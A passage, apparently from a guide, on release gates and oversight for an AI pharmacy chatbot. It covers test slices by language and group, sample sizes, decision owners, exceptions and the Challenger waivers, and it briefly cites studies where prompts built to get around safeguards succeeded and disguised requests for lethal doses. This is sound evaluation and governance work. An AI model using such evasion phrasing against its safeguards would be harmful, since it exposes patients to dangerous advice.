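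The chain can't test every combination, so it should pick those where one difficulty makes another worse. Children's doses often depend on weight, and a parent may measure them with a spoon. If the assistant uses the Spanish word for tablespoon instead of teaspoon, the child gets three times the dose. There is little public evidence on this combination. *Evaluating Accuracy, Reliability, and Interpretability of Large Language Model Responses* (Haver, Yi and colleagues) compared English and Spanish answers about constipation in children, but used only four questions.

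Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, had language models answer medical questions from simulated patients who differed in sex, age and ethnicity. The answers to Indigenous and intersex patients were harder to read, and such differences were larger for groups that combined these traits. The researchers compared the language of the answers, so the result doesn't show that the advice was less safe.

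### Differences between kinds of request and users

The best evidence from real users suggests that the kind of question matters more than the age or gender of the person asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated the responses for safety from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst response scored 3 or less. This category is much broader than the pharmacy's definition of dangerous advice, since it can include a failure to recommend seeing a doctor.

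Depending on the country, 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. Age and gender made little difference in most countries, but in Nigeria 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk and 10.0% of men's.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then had the model rate 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with information that the users had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of those first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. Ratings for fitness and lifestyle advice changed most. This had been among the safest categories, but between 55% and 68% of its conversations were rated high-risk once the information was added. Lifting weights is fine for most people but may injure someone who has just had surgery. The pharmacy should therefore have a slice for patients who mention a condition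 or another medicine earlier in the conversation.

These rates don't describe whole populations, because the participants were paid volunteers from a crowdworking platform. Clinicians didn't rate the responses or find out whether anyone came to harm. Scoring each conversation by its worst response gives longer conversations more chances to count as high-risk, so some of the differences between groups may reflect conversation length.

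### Differences between languages

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report how several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Overall, the results in other languages were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. But when prompts were designed to get around the safeguards, at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. The institutes ran the test only once per language, so small differences mean little.

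The test also compared a language-model grader with human graders, who disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The pharmacy therefore has to check its grader in Spanish, even if the grader works well in English.

Newer models may have smaller gaps. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average on the multilingual set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because the multilingual set includes English, these differences understate the gap. If a quarter of that set is the same 670 English prompts, as seems likely, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.49 in the other three languages. Even a score that rounds to 1.00 could include more failures than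 the pharmacy could accept.

A model can also pass such tests and still recommend the wrong treatment to a patient. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matching questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers rated the 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. The five small models that can run on local hardware gave harmful answers 5% of the time in English and 38% in Hausa. The raters agreed poorly on what counted as harm, and the Hausa rate fell to 25% after the researchers settled the disputes.

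The sixth model, a frontier model from Google, gave no harmful answers. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies with small models, not with Hausa. The contrast supports this conclusion, but the frontier model gave at most 12 answers in Hausa. That is too few for a pharmacy to release it to Hausa speakers, because 12 harmless answers are compatible with a harmful rate of up to 22%.

Testers also shouldn't assume that English is the safest language. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, reports that all six specialised medical models it compared did worse on similar tests in English.

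### How many cases each slice needs

The zero-failure formula applies to a slice as it does to the whole test. Forty cases without a dangerous answer support only the claim that the rate of dangerous answers is at most 7.2%. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes about 300 cases without a dangerous answer.

Showing a rate of at most 0.1% in each of ten slices would take 29,950 cases, or about 2,500 hours of grading. Suppose the chain therefore sets a limit of 1% for each slice and keeps the 0.1% limit for all conversations together. This concession lets one group face ten times the risk that the chain accepts overall, which allows 20 dangerous answers a month in a slice with 2,000 monthly conversations. The 1% limit will still catch the 4% rate in Spanish questions about children, but only if those questions have their own slice, because Spanish conversations as a whole have a rate of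 0.45%. For slices where a mistake could kill someone, the chain may want to grade all 2,995 cases needed to show a rate of at most 0.1%.

As with any set of hard gates, adding slices makes a good version more likely to fail one by chance. If version B's true failure rate is 0.02% everywhere and the gate allows no failures, it has a 45% chance of failing at least one of ten 300-case slices. Allowing one failure per slice requires 473 cases in each to keep the same 1% limit, but reduces that chance to 4%.

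| Rule for each of ten slices | Total cases | Grading time | Chance that a version with a true rate of 0.02% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, no failures | 3,000 | 250 hours | 45% |
| 473 cases, at most one failure | 4,730 | 394 hours | 4% |

The extra 144 hours are probably cheaper than holding back a good version almost half the time.

### When there are too few cases

If a slice has too few test cases, the chain either holds the release or excludes that group or use from it. Suppose testers find only 40 questions in Spanish about children's medicines, and all 40 answers are safe. The rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 7.2%, so the chain could send these questions to a pharmacist and use version B for the other 99% of conversations.

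The filter that recognises these questions needs its own test. If it misses 5% of them, 100 conversations a month still reach version B, and if 4% of those get dangerous answers, that is four a month. Keeping version A for these questions is better only if there is evidence that version A answers them safely. Excluding a use is also much easier to justify than excluding people. If the chain turned Spanish speakers away altogether, they would get a worse service, and the chain might be breaking discrimination law.

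Utah is running a trial of an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions or handling controlled substances. The system covers 191 common drugs, and Doctronic has excluded all injectable ones until the system has proved safe, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

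Reports differ on how many cases doctors must check first. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the first 250 patients are checked in real time and another 1,000 afterwards. With 250 prescriptions per class and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for each class would be 1.2%. But 250 patients spread over 191 drugs would leave many drugs with little more than one patient each, which is almost no evidence about any one drug.

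Published comparisons can also have too few cases to detect a difference between groups. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested three chatbots on questions from patients with diabetes. Advice was harmful or contradicted guidelines in 11 of 138 English answers (8.0%) and 19 of 138 Arabic ones (13.8%). The difference was not statistically significant, but detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would have taken about 450 answers per language. A gate with a 1% limit on such answers would block the chatbots in both languages.

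### Oversampling and reweighting

Testers would have to draw about 47,300 random conversations to get 473 Spanish questions about children. They should instead oversample this slice, making it a larger share of the test than it is of real traffic. The 473 questions must all be different, since repeating a question adds little.

After oversampling, the plain average no longer estimates the rate that patients will face. Suppose testers put 2,000 questions to version B from each of the four groups in the first table and find 1, 1, 1 and 80 dangerous answers. The plain average is 83 in 8,000, or 1.04%. To estimate the real rate, they multiply each group's rate by its share of traffic and add the results:

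0.81 × 0.05% + 0.09 × 0.05% + 0.09 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.09%

The overall limit applies to this reweighted figure, and the 4% still blocks release to the Spanish-speaking parents. Zeloni and colleagues' gate weights each category by its share of the test set unless the user enters real traffic shares. Their reports show which weights the gate used.

Reweighting makes the overall estimate less precise. English questions about adults make up 81% of the traffic, so the estimate depends mostly on the 2,000 cases from that group. If the groups had similar rates, the 8,000 answers would provide about as much information on the overall rate as a random sample of 2,974. It is often simpler to test the overall limit on a random sample and collect extra cases for the small groups.

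Each group's share of conversations can also change. If Spanish questions about children rose from 1% to 2% of conversations and English questions about adults fell by one percentage point, the overall rate would be 0.13%. Version B would then exceed the limit even though the system had not changed.

### Borrowing evidence from other slices

A statistician might object that it is wasteful to analyse every slice separately. If version B answers safely in nine slices, that is some evidence about the tenth. Pooling methods use this evidence by moving each slice's estimate towards the average, and they move it furthest where there are few cases. A simple version is

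pooled rate = (failures in the slice + m × average rate) ÷ (cases in the slice + m)

where m is the number of cases that the average counts for. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a more elaborate method for combined groups. It gave considerably more accurate estimates than separate analysis, especially for small groups, and remained reliable for some with fewer than 25 cases.

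Combining results from similar slices can also reveal a problem that each one shows only weakly. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B with 75 prompts in each of six languages. It found no unsafe responses in English and five to eight in each of the others. Five in Tagalog against none in English is weak evidence after a correction for comparing five languages. But the five languages together had 35 unsafe responses in 375, a difference from English that would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal. An automatic classifier labelled the responses, and the researchers did not check its labels with native speakers, so part of the gap may come from the classifier.

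In a release gate, pooling can hide a group whose rate really is different. Suppose testers find two dangerous answers to 40 Spanish questions about children, a rate of 5%. If the overall average is 0.05% and is given the weight of 400 cases, the pooled rate is 2.2 ÷ 440, or 0.5%. That is below the 1% limit, even though two of the 40 answers could have seriously injured a child.

According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), pooling, or replacing a slice's own estimate with the average, reduces the expected squared error only if the slice's true rate differs from the average by less than the typical random error of its own estimate. If a slice has 40 cases and a true rate of 0.5%, and the average is 0.05%, the difference is 0.45 percentage points and the random error is about 1.1 points, so pooling helps. If the true rate is 4%, the difference is 3.95 points and the random error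 is 3.1 points, so pooling makes the estimate worse. The testers don't know the true rate, so they can't tell whether pooling will help.

The chain can still use pooled results to decide where to test more or to justify a hold. But it should pass a slice only if it has enough cases from that slice. This takes more testing than is statistically efficient, and it prevents the chain from clearing version B for Spanish-speaking parents based on a safe record with English-speaking adults.

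### Where to stop

The list of possible slices has no natural end. Six bases for dividing the cases, with four categories in each, give 4,096 combinations. At 473 cases each, these would require 1.9 million test cases, and some groups might not have 473 patients. *meval* (2025), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, describes the same problem in evaluations that combine gender, age and technical factors. With 100 slices instead of ten, version B at a true rate of 0.02% would also fail in at least one slice 34% of the time, even with one failure allowed in each.

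This is a good argument for a short list. For comparison, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) deals with clinical trials that examine about 10 to 30 subgroups, all chosen in advance. The pharmacy could start with ten slices and add a combination only if someone can explain how it might lead to serious harm. A question can count towards several slices, so a Spanish question about a child's dose also adds to the evidence on Spanish and on doses. If testers have oversampled such questions, they need to reweight the results for those larger slices too.

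Testers may still explore the results for slices that nobody listed, but they will find false alarms. Suppose they divide 4,000 answers into 100 slices of 40, and the true rate of dangerous answers is 0.1% in every slice. There is a 98% chance that at least one slice contains a dangerous answer, giving it an observed rate of at least 2.5%. That answer still counts against the overall limit. To find out whether the slice has a problem of its own, testers need to test new questions from it. A pharmacist can answer those patients until the results are in.

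## Naming the decision owner and handling exceptions

Someone has to decide that a pharmacist, rather than version B, will answer those patients, and the gate record should name that person before testing begins. It should also name the people who produce the evidence, review it, grant exceptions and stop the assistant after release, because these jobs conflict if one person does several of them.

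| Role | At the pharmacy chain | What can go wrong without a separate person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the evidence | The evaluation team, with pharmacists who grade the answers | The decision owner stops the testing as soon as the results look good |
| Reviews the evidence | A medication-safety specialist who worked on neither version B nor its tests | Nobody looks for the questions that the testers left out |
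| Decides on release | The chief pharmacist | The developers approve their own work |
| Grants exceptions | The chair of the medical board | The decision owner waives any limit that gets in the way |
| Stops the assistant after release | The pharmacist on duty | The assistant keeps running while staff try to reach the decision owner |

The reviewer needs to see the answers themselves, because a summary contains only what the testers noticed. If the graders overlooked ten dangerous answers among 2,995, a reviewer who regrades a random 300 has a 65% chance of finding at least one. Concentrating on answers about doses and interactions would probably improve those odds.

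Stopping the assistant should be much easier than releasing it. If a fault raised the rate of dangerous advice to 4%, version B would produce about 11 dangerous answers an hour. A duty pharmacist who can switch back to version A without asking anyone might stop them within the hour. Waiting a week for a committee meeting would result in almost 1,900. A mistaken stop deprives patients of the better version for only a few hours, provided that version A still works. Only the chief pharmacist should be able to put version B back into service.

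### One owner, with no bonus for launching

A committee can bring together pharmacists, engineers and lawyers, but it weakens the gate if no single member answers for the decision, because each can assume that someone else has read the full results. In an invented example, one owner who reads the whole test report notices 90% of its serious flaws, while five committee members who skim it notice 30% each. Even if the five notice flaws independently, together they find 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%, and they find fewer if they all rely on the same summary.

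The committee can still advise the chief pharmacist, who then signs the decision and writes down why she rejected any objections. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The record should also name a deputy. The release waits if neither the owner nor the deputy is available.

How the owner is paid can affect the decision. If the head of product decided, and her bonus depended on launching version B this quarter, she would gain from the launch immediately, while an injury might come to light months later or never. Even an honest owner could be swayed by this, because interpreting test results requires judgment, such as whether a disputed dose counts as dangerous, and she would have a reason to settle every doubt in favour of launching.

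An owner who is blamed only for injuries has the opposite bias, and may keep a dangerous version A in service because nobody blames her for that. The chief pharmacist should therefore also answer for harm caused by delay, and her pay should not depend on launch dates or on how many releases she blocks.

### What software may decide alone

An automated gate can safely act alone when its action does not expose patients to a new risk. It can block a build that fails a known warfarin question, hold one with missing results, or restore version A if version B loses its connection to the medicines database. It can also send a build on to the next offline test, since no patient will see the answers. A person should decide on any release to patients, any disputed grade and any exception.

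An automatic pass is not enough. In simulations by Zeloni and colleagues, the stricter setting of their gate still promoted 22% to 35% of candidates that were truly worse than the version they would replace, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler gate. In the firm's actual work, consultants review the cases that the gate does not promote. That is sensible for sorting out failures, but the pharmacy also needs someone to review the passes, because wrongly promoted candidates reach patients.

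Anyone who can edit the limits in the software can grant an exception without asking anybody. Zeloni and colleagues keep the limits in a versioned settings file and store a copy with each run, so a reader can later see which limits applied. The pharmacy could go further and require the medical board's written approval before anyone changes a hard limit in the software.

### How Waymo approves driving software

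Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has published an unusually detailed account of its approval process. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents twelve criteria the company uses to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies this analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

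| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether staff have analysed the hazards and verified the remedies |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their tests, and the risk this leaves |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference model such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
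| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury |
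| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible consequence |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of vehicles in service, with the option of suspending the service |

Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A Steering Committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and decides on the release afterwards. A separate team writes the safety case, the documented argument that the whole process works, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. After release, the Field Safety programme monitors for new risks and can suspend some or all of the service in response.

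This covers four of the pharmacy's five roles. The missing one is a separate authority for exceptions, which the Safety Board hardly needs because missing a target does not formally block a release. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion dominates the others and that Waymo has no formal gating among them. The Board combines the evidence qualitatively, so a good result on one criterion can in principle offset a poor one on another. Still, a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past.

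Some criteria contain minimum scores. In collision avoidance testing, each group of scenarios has its own passing score. A good result can offset a bad one within the same group, but a strong result against other cars can't raise the score for pedestrians. The Board still decides how a failed group affects the release.

Waymo says it relies on judgment because nobody can yet combine risks from so many different sources into one number. That is a good argument against a single score, but the Board could still apply a few hard limits alongside its judgment. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the Board would accept worse behaviour near cyclists in return for fewer collisions overall. The paper also omits the numerical targets and doesn't explain who sits on the Board or how it settles disagreements. All the bodies it describes are internal, and all its authors work for Waymo.

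The Board can also attach conditions to an approval, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the software gradually, capping total mileage, or allowing more miles in cities that Waymo knows better. The pharmacy chain could similarly give version B only 10% of conversations. As in a small trial, this cap limits the number of patients at risk but not the risk to each of them. It is therefore useful when the chain is unsure how version B will behave, but it doesn't make a known failure acceptable.

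### An exception, step by step

Suppose version B passes every hard gate but takes 3.4 seconds on average to answer, above the limit of 3.0. Speed is a soft criterion, so the chief pharmacist may trade it against clarity as long as the average stays within 3.0 seconds. A slower version, such as B, needs an exception from the chair of the medical board. The completed form might look like this (the figures are invented).

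| Step | Entry for version B |
|---|---|
| Unmet criterion | Average answer time of at most 3.0 seconds |
| Evidence | 3.4 seconds in 2,000 shadow conversations, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 3.5 |
| Residual risk | About 400 more patients a month leave before the answer appears, four of them with an urgent question |
| Compensating safeguard | The app shows the emergency number and a pharmacist's phone number while patients wait |
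| Approver | The chair of the medical board |
| End date | 30 days after release |
| Conditions of withdrawal | The average exceeds 3.6 seconds on any day, or the phone numbers fail to appear |
| Register | An internal list of all exceptions, with a public summary |

The exception request should cover one criterion and one version. The evidence has to show how far version B misses the limit. Here the whole interval lies above 3.0 seconds, so more testing would not turn the failure into a pass. If the testers had timed only 20 answers, the right outcome would be a hold, because the necessary measurement would still be missing and an exception can't replace it.

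The residual risk should be given in numbers, because the chair can't judge the risk from "slightly slower". Suppose records of version A's slower answers suggest that the extra 0.4 seconds makes another 0.2% of patients, or 400 people a month, leave before the answer appears. If one in 100 of them has an urgent question, four urgent questions a month go unanswered.

The compensating safeguard must reduce that particular harm. Clearer answers don't help patients who have already left, but a phone number that appears immediately may. The testers should check that patients notice the number, and the on-call pharmacist needs time to take the calls.

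The chief pharmacist requests the exception and the chair decides. If the chief pharmacist could approve it herself, the limit would bind her only when she wanted it to. After 30 days, the software should restore version A automatically unless version B meets the limit or the chair has approved a renewal, so that the exception doesn't continue just because nobody remembered to end it. The duty pharmacist can withdraw the exception earlier if one of the conditions occurs.

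The register lets the chair see how exceptions add up. Three exceptions might each look harmless but all rely on the same pharmacist to answer the phone. The register also shows when the chain keeps waiving the same limit. A 30-day exception renewed 11 times lasts almost a year, during which about 4,800 patients would leave without an answer. The chain could allow one renewal if the developers have made measurable progress, but after that the developers must fix the delay. If patients turn out not to mind waiting 3.4 seconds, the board should raise the limit openly.

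AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* similarly recommends documenting what remains unresolved and having stakeholders reassess whether the business objectives still support the release. That reassessment is reasonable when the unmet criterion concerns speed, but not when it concerns dangerous advice from the system.

### Whether a hard gate can have exceptions

The exception procedure for slow answers can't apply to dangerous advice. If the chair could approve version B at 0.11% because of its other merits, the 0.1% limit would be a soft criterion rather than a hard gate.

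The chain still needs a way to correct a bad rule. The medical board set the limit, so only the board may change it. Any change must apply only to later releases and come with written reasons. For example, the board could decide to count missed emergencies together with dangerous advice, which would favour version B because it recognised 100 more emergencies a month. Version B would remain blocked under the old rule, but the developers could resubmit it under the new one, with new test questions.

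If the new test takes a week, about 23 emergencies that version B would have caught will go unrecognised. The delay is needed to prevent the board from rewriting the rule around a result it has just seen. A board under pressure could still change the limit before every launch, but each change would apply to all later versions and be recorded with a written reason. That makes a concession more conspicuous than a waiver for one release, though the board might still make one.

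The chain also doesn't need an exception if version A suddenly proves dangerous, because the duty pharmacist can stop it or restrict it to safe questions without releasing an untested version B.

### How NASA came to waive a launch constraint six times

Each joint between the segments of the Space Shuttle's boosters had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, traced how NASA gradually accepted damage to these rings. NASA's rules required a backup for critical parts. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, formally accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first failed. NASA waived the backup requirement for the joints on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials said in interviews that it did so to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed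 the waiver denied this.

The O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints were not meant to come into contact with hot gas. When some came back eroded, engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, calculated that the erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A test ring with 0.095 inches of damage had still sealed, so they considered the shuttle safe to fly. Then a ring from an April 1985 flight was found to have lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. It had never sealed, and the backup ring was eroded too.

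In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, and a committee at Marshall responded by imposing a "launch constraint". Marshall defined this as a problem that should stop launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to believe it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, four of which came back with erosion in the same type of joint. He testified that a constraint meant the problem had to be "addressed" at the readiness review before each flight, which was a weaker requirement than Marshall's definition.

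NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's flight did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. The readiness review paperwork was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at about 31°F, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below that temperature, but the company's managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials never heard about the dispute. The Commission considered it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

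NASA had imposed the waived constraint because of erosion in a nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. Field joints had also shown erosion, but NASA had placed no similar constraint on them. Still, if the nozzle joint constraint had actually stopped launches, Challenger would have stayed on the ground until engineers had dealt with that joint.

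The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people involved were not reckless and mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged rings, engineers and managers took that damage as normal and judged the next flight against it. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". Her account adds to the Commission's criticism that Marshall failed to report the constraint, and it suggests that following the rules more strictly would not have been enough.

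The safe flights were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. At 95% confidence, six flights without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 39% per flight, and even all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster are compatible with a rate of up to 12%. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if it renewed an exception because nobody had complained in the first month.

To guard against this drift, a waiver procedure should prevent the person who imposed a limit from waiving it alone, as Mulloy did. It should also require each renewal to compare the result with the original limit, so that damage accepted last time does not become the new standard.

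### Waivers in US federal agencies

US federal agencies have a written waiver procedure for "high-impact" AI, set out in the Executive Office of the President's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, health or access to public services. Agencies must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. Someone inside the agency who was not involved in development reviews the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments and signs.

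Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a specific system. The officer must consult other relevant officials and justify the waiver in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system. The justification must be that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

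The officer can't delegate the decision and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary with the justification, or state that it has no active waivers. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and reassess it when conditions change significantly. The officer may revoke a waiver at any time. Pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them.

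The procedure has most of the steps in the pharmacy's form, and its requirement for a public summary is stricter than many companies would accept. But an agency can keep a waiver indefinitely by certifying it every year, and the memo doesn't require a compensating safeguard. The official who grants waivers also has a duty to promote the use of AI in the agency, which is a milder conflict of interest than that of a product manager with a launch bonus.

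The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given its chief AI officer much broader powers. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that under a revised directive, the officer may waive any of the department's own requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as arresting or searching people solely on the basis of an AI system's output. The officer must consult other officials and document the technical and operational reasons, and can't waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy. The officer can also approve AI uses and order their retirement, and so holds three of the five roles. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the provision has alarmed experts.

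M-25-21 still limits what DHS can waive for high-impact AI in its ordinary work. But the directive also covers national security systems, where M-25-21 does not apply, although other laws and policies may.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the systems. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that some had complied, while a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

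Months later, the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact systems that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had deployed to help select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS agreed to complete its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Under M-25-21, an agency without a waiver should stop using a non-compliant system in the meantime.

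An agency can also avoid the requirements without a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Some agencies reclassified systems around the April deadline. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of job applicants probably aren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Such a decision may be correct, since a tool that only sorts documents differs from one that rejects candidates. But it has a broader effect than a waiver, because all the minimum practices no longer apply.

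M-25-21 partly addresses this. If an official decides that a use the memo presumes to be high-impact is not, the official must explain why in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision. The pharmacy needs a similar rule, because its product team could avoid the gate by calling version B a minor update. The chief pharmacist should decide whether the gate applies, and the register should list every release that she exempts.

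## Deciding when a gate result expires

After release, the product team could also avoid the gate by calling each change minor. But the approval loses value even if nobody changes the system, because a pass is evidence only about the version, settings, users and attacks that the testers covered.

An unchanged model can start to fail when people use it differently. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system that met its requirements when tested still meets them later. For example, if the pharmacy chain advertises version B to parents of newborns, version B will get questions that hardly appeared in the test sample.

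People also discover new attacks over time. Suppose testers made 300 disguised requests for a lethal dose and version B refused them all. A month later, somebody publishes a new way of phrasing the request, and it works 12 times in 300. Version B has not changed, but the clean result applied only to the attacks the testers knew.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that current models normally don't learn while people use them, so developers can test each update as a fixed system. If version B began learning from earlier conversations and adapting its advice, it could start to behave differently from the system that was tested, even if no one released an update. The chain would then have to test copies of the running system at short intervals or switch the learning off.

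### Triggers that somebody can measure

"Review if circumstances change" is a poor expiry trigger because people can always argue about whether the change is big enough. The gate record should state each trigger so that a staff member or a program can check it. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Measurable form for version B | Why the old result is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
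| Elapsed time | 180 days since the test | New medicines and warnings have appeared |
| Changed model or prompt | Any difference from the tested configuration | The testers examined another system |
| New tools or permissions | Any tool, data source or permission missing from the gate record | A wrong answer may become a wrong action |
| Changed traffic | The rate of dangerous advice, reweighted with last month's traffic, exceeds 0.1% | The old average assumed a different mix of questions |
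| Higher volume | More than 200,000 conversations in a month | The medical board derived its limit from that number |
| Better methods of drawing out capabilities | A new method produces dangerous advice at least once in 300 attempts | The testers used weaker methods |
| Incident | One serious injury linked to an answer | The safeguards failed in practice |
| Replaced comparator | Any new reference version that testers have not compared with version B | "No worse" referred to a different system |
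| Leaked or faulty test | Ordinary errors are at least 1 percentage point more common on 1,000 new questions than on 1,000 stored ones | The stored questions have become too easy or out of date |

The board tolerates up to one serious injury a month, but even one reported injury should reopen the decision, because the chain probably hears about only some of the injuries that occur.

At 250,000 conversations a month, the board's limit of one serious injury means that no more than 0.08% of answers can contain dangerous advice. Finding no dangerous advice in 2,995 test cases is not enough to show that the rate is that low.

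Software can detect most configuration changes by comparing the prompts, filters and tool settings with stored copies of the tested ones, but this comparison won't reveal a change that a supplier makes to a model without renaming it. The chain should therefore have a contract for a fixed model version, and should ask the assistant the same few hundred questions every day to check whether the answers suddenly change.

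### A weekly alarm

The chain also needs a trigger for a rise in dangerous advice that nobody has an explanation for. Suppose pharmacists review 2,000 random conversations a week, and the chief pharmacist has to reopen the release decision if they find three or more dangerous answers. The chance of an alarm is one minus the chance of finding none, one or two. With n = 2,000 conversations and a true rate of p, this is

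1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1) − ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)^(n−2)

| True rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Chance within four weeks | Dangerous answers a week in all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.8% | 3% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 32% | 79% | 46 |
| 0.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 231 |

When the true rate of dangerous answers is 0.02%, the alarm goes off about once every two and a half years. The alarm almost always detects a rise to 0.5% in the first week. A rise to just above 0.1% takes about three weeks to detect on average, and version B gives about 140 dangerous answers in that time.

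An alarm at two dangerous answers would catch a rate of 0.1% in 59% of weeks, but it would also go off about three times a year for a version with a rate of 0.02%. Adding the results over four weeks works better for small increases. With 8,000 conversations and an alarm at six dangerous answers, the chance of an alarm is 81% at a true rate of 0.1% and only 0.6% at 0.02%. The weekly alarm is still necessary because a large increase needs to be detected in less than four weeks.

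It takes six dangerous answers in a week to show, at 95% confidence, that version B is over the limit. The chief pharmacist could therefore start a review at three and withdraw version B immediately at six.

At five minutes per conversation, the reviews take 167 hours a week, the work of about four full-time pharmacists. Reviewing 500 conversations would reduce this to 42 hours, but at a true rate of 0.1% the same alarm would then go off in only 1.4% of weeks. A language-model grader could save time, but the alarm would not count any answers the grader missed.

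As in the tests before release, a random sample covers small groups poorly. Only about 20 of the 2,000 conversations would be Spanish questions about children, so the chain needs a separate, larger sample for each group where mistakes could be serious.

### Failures that only appeared in use

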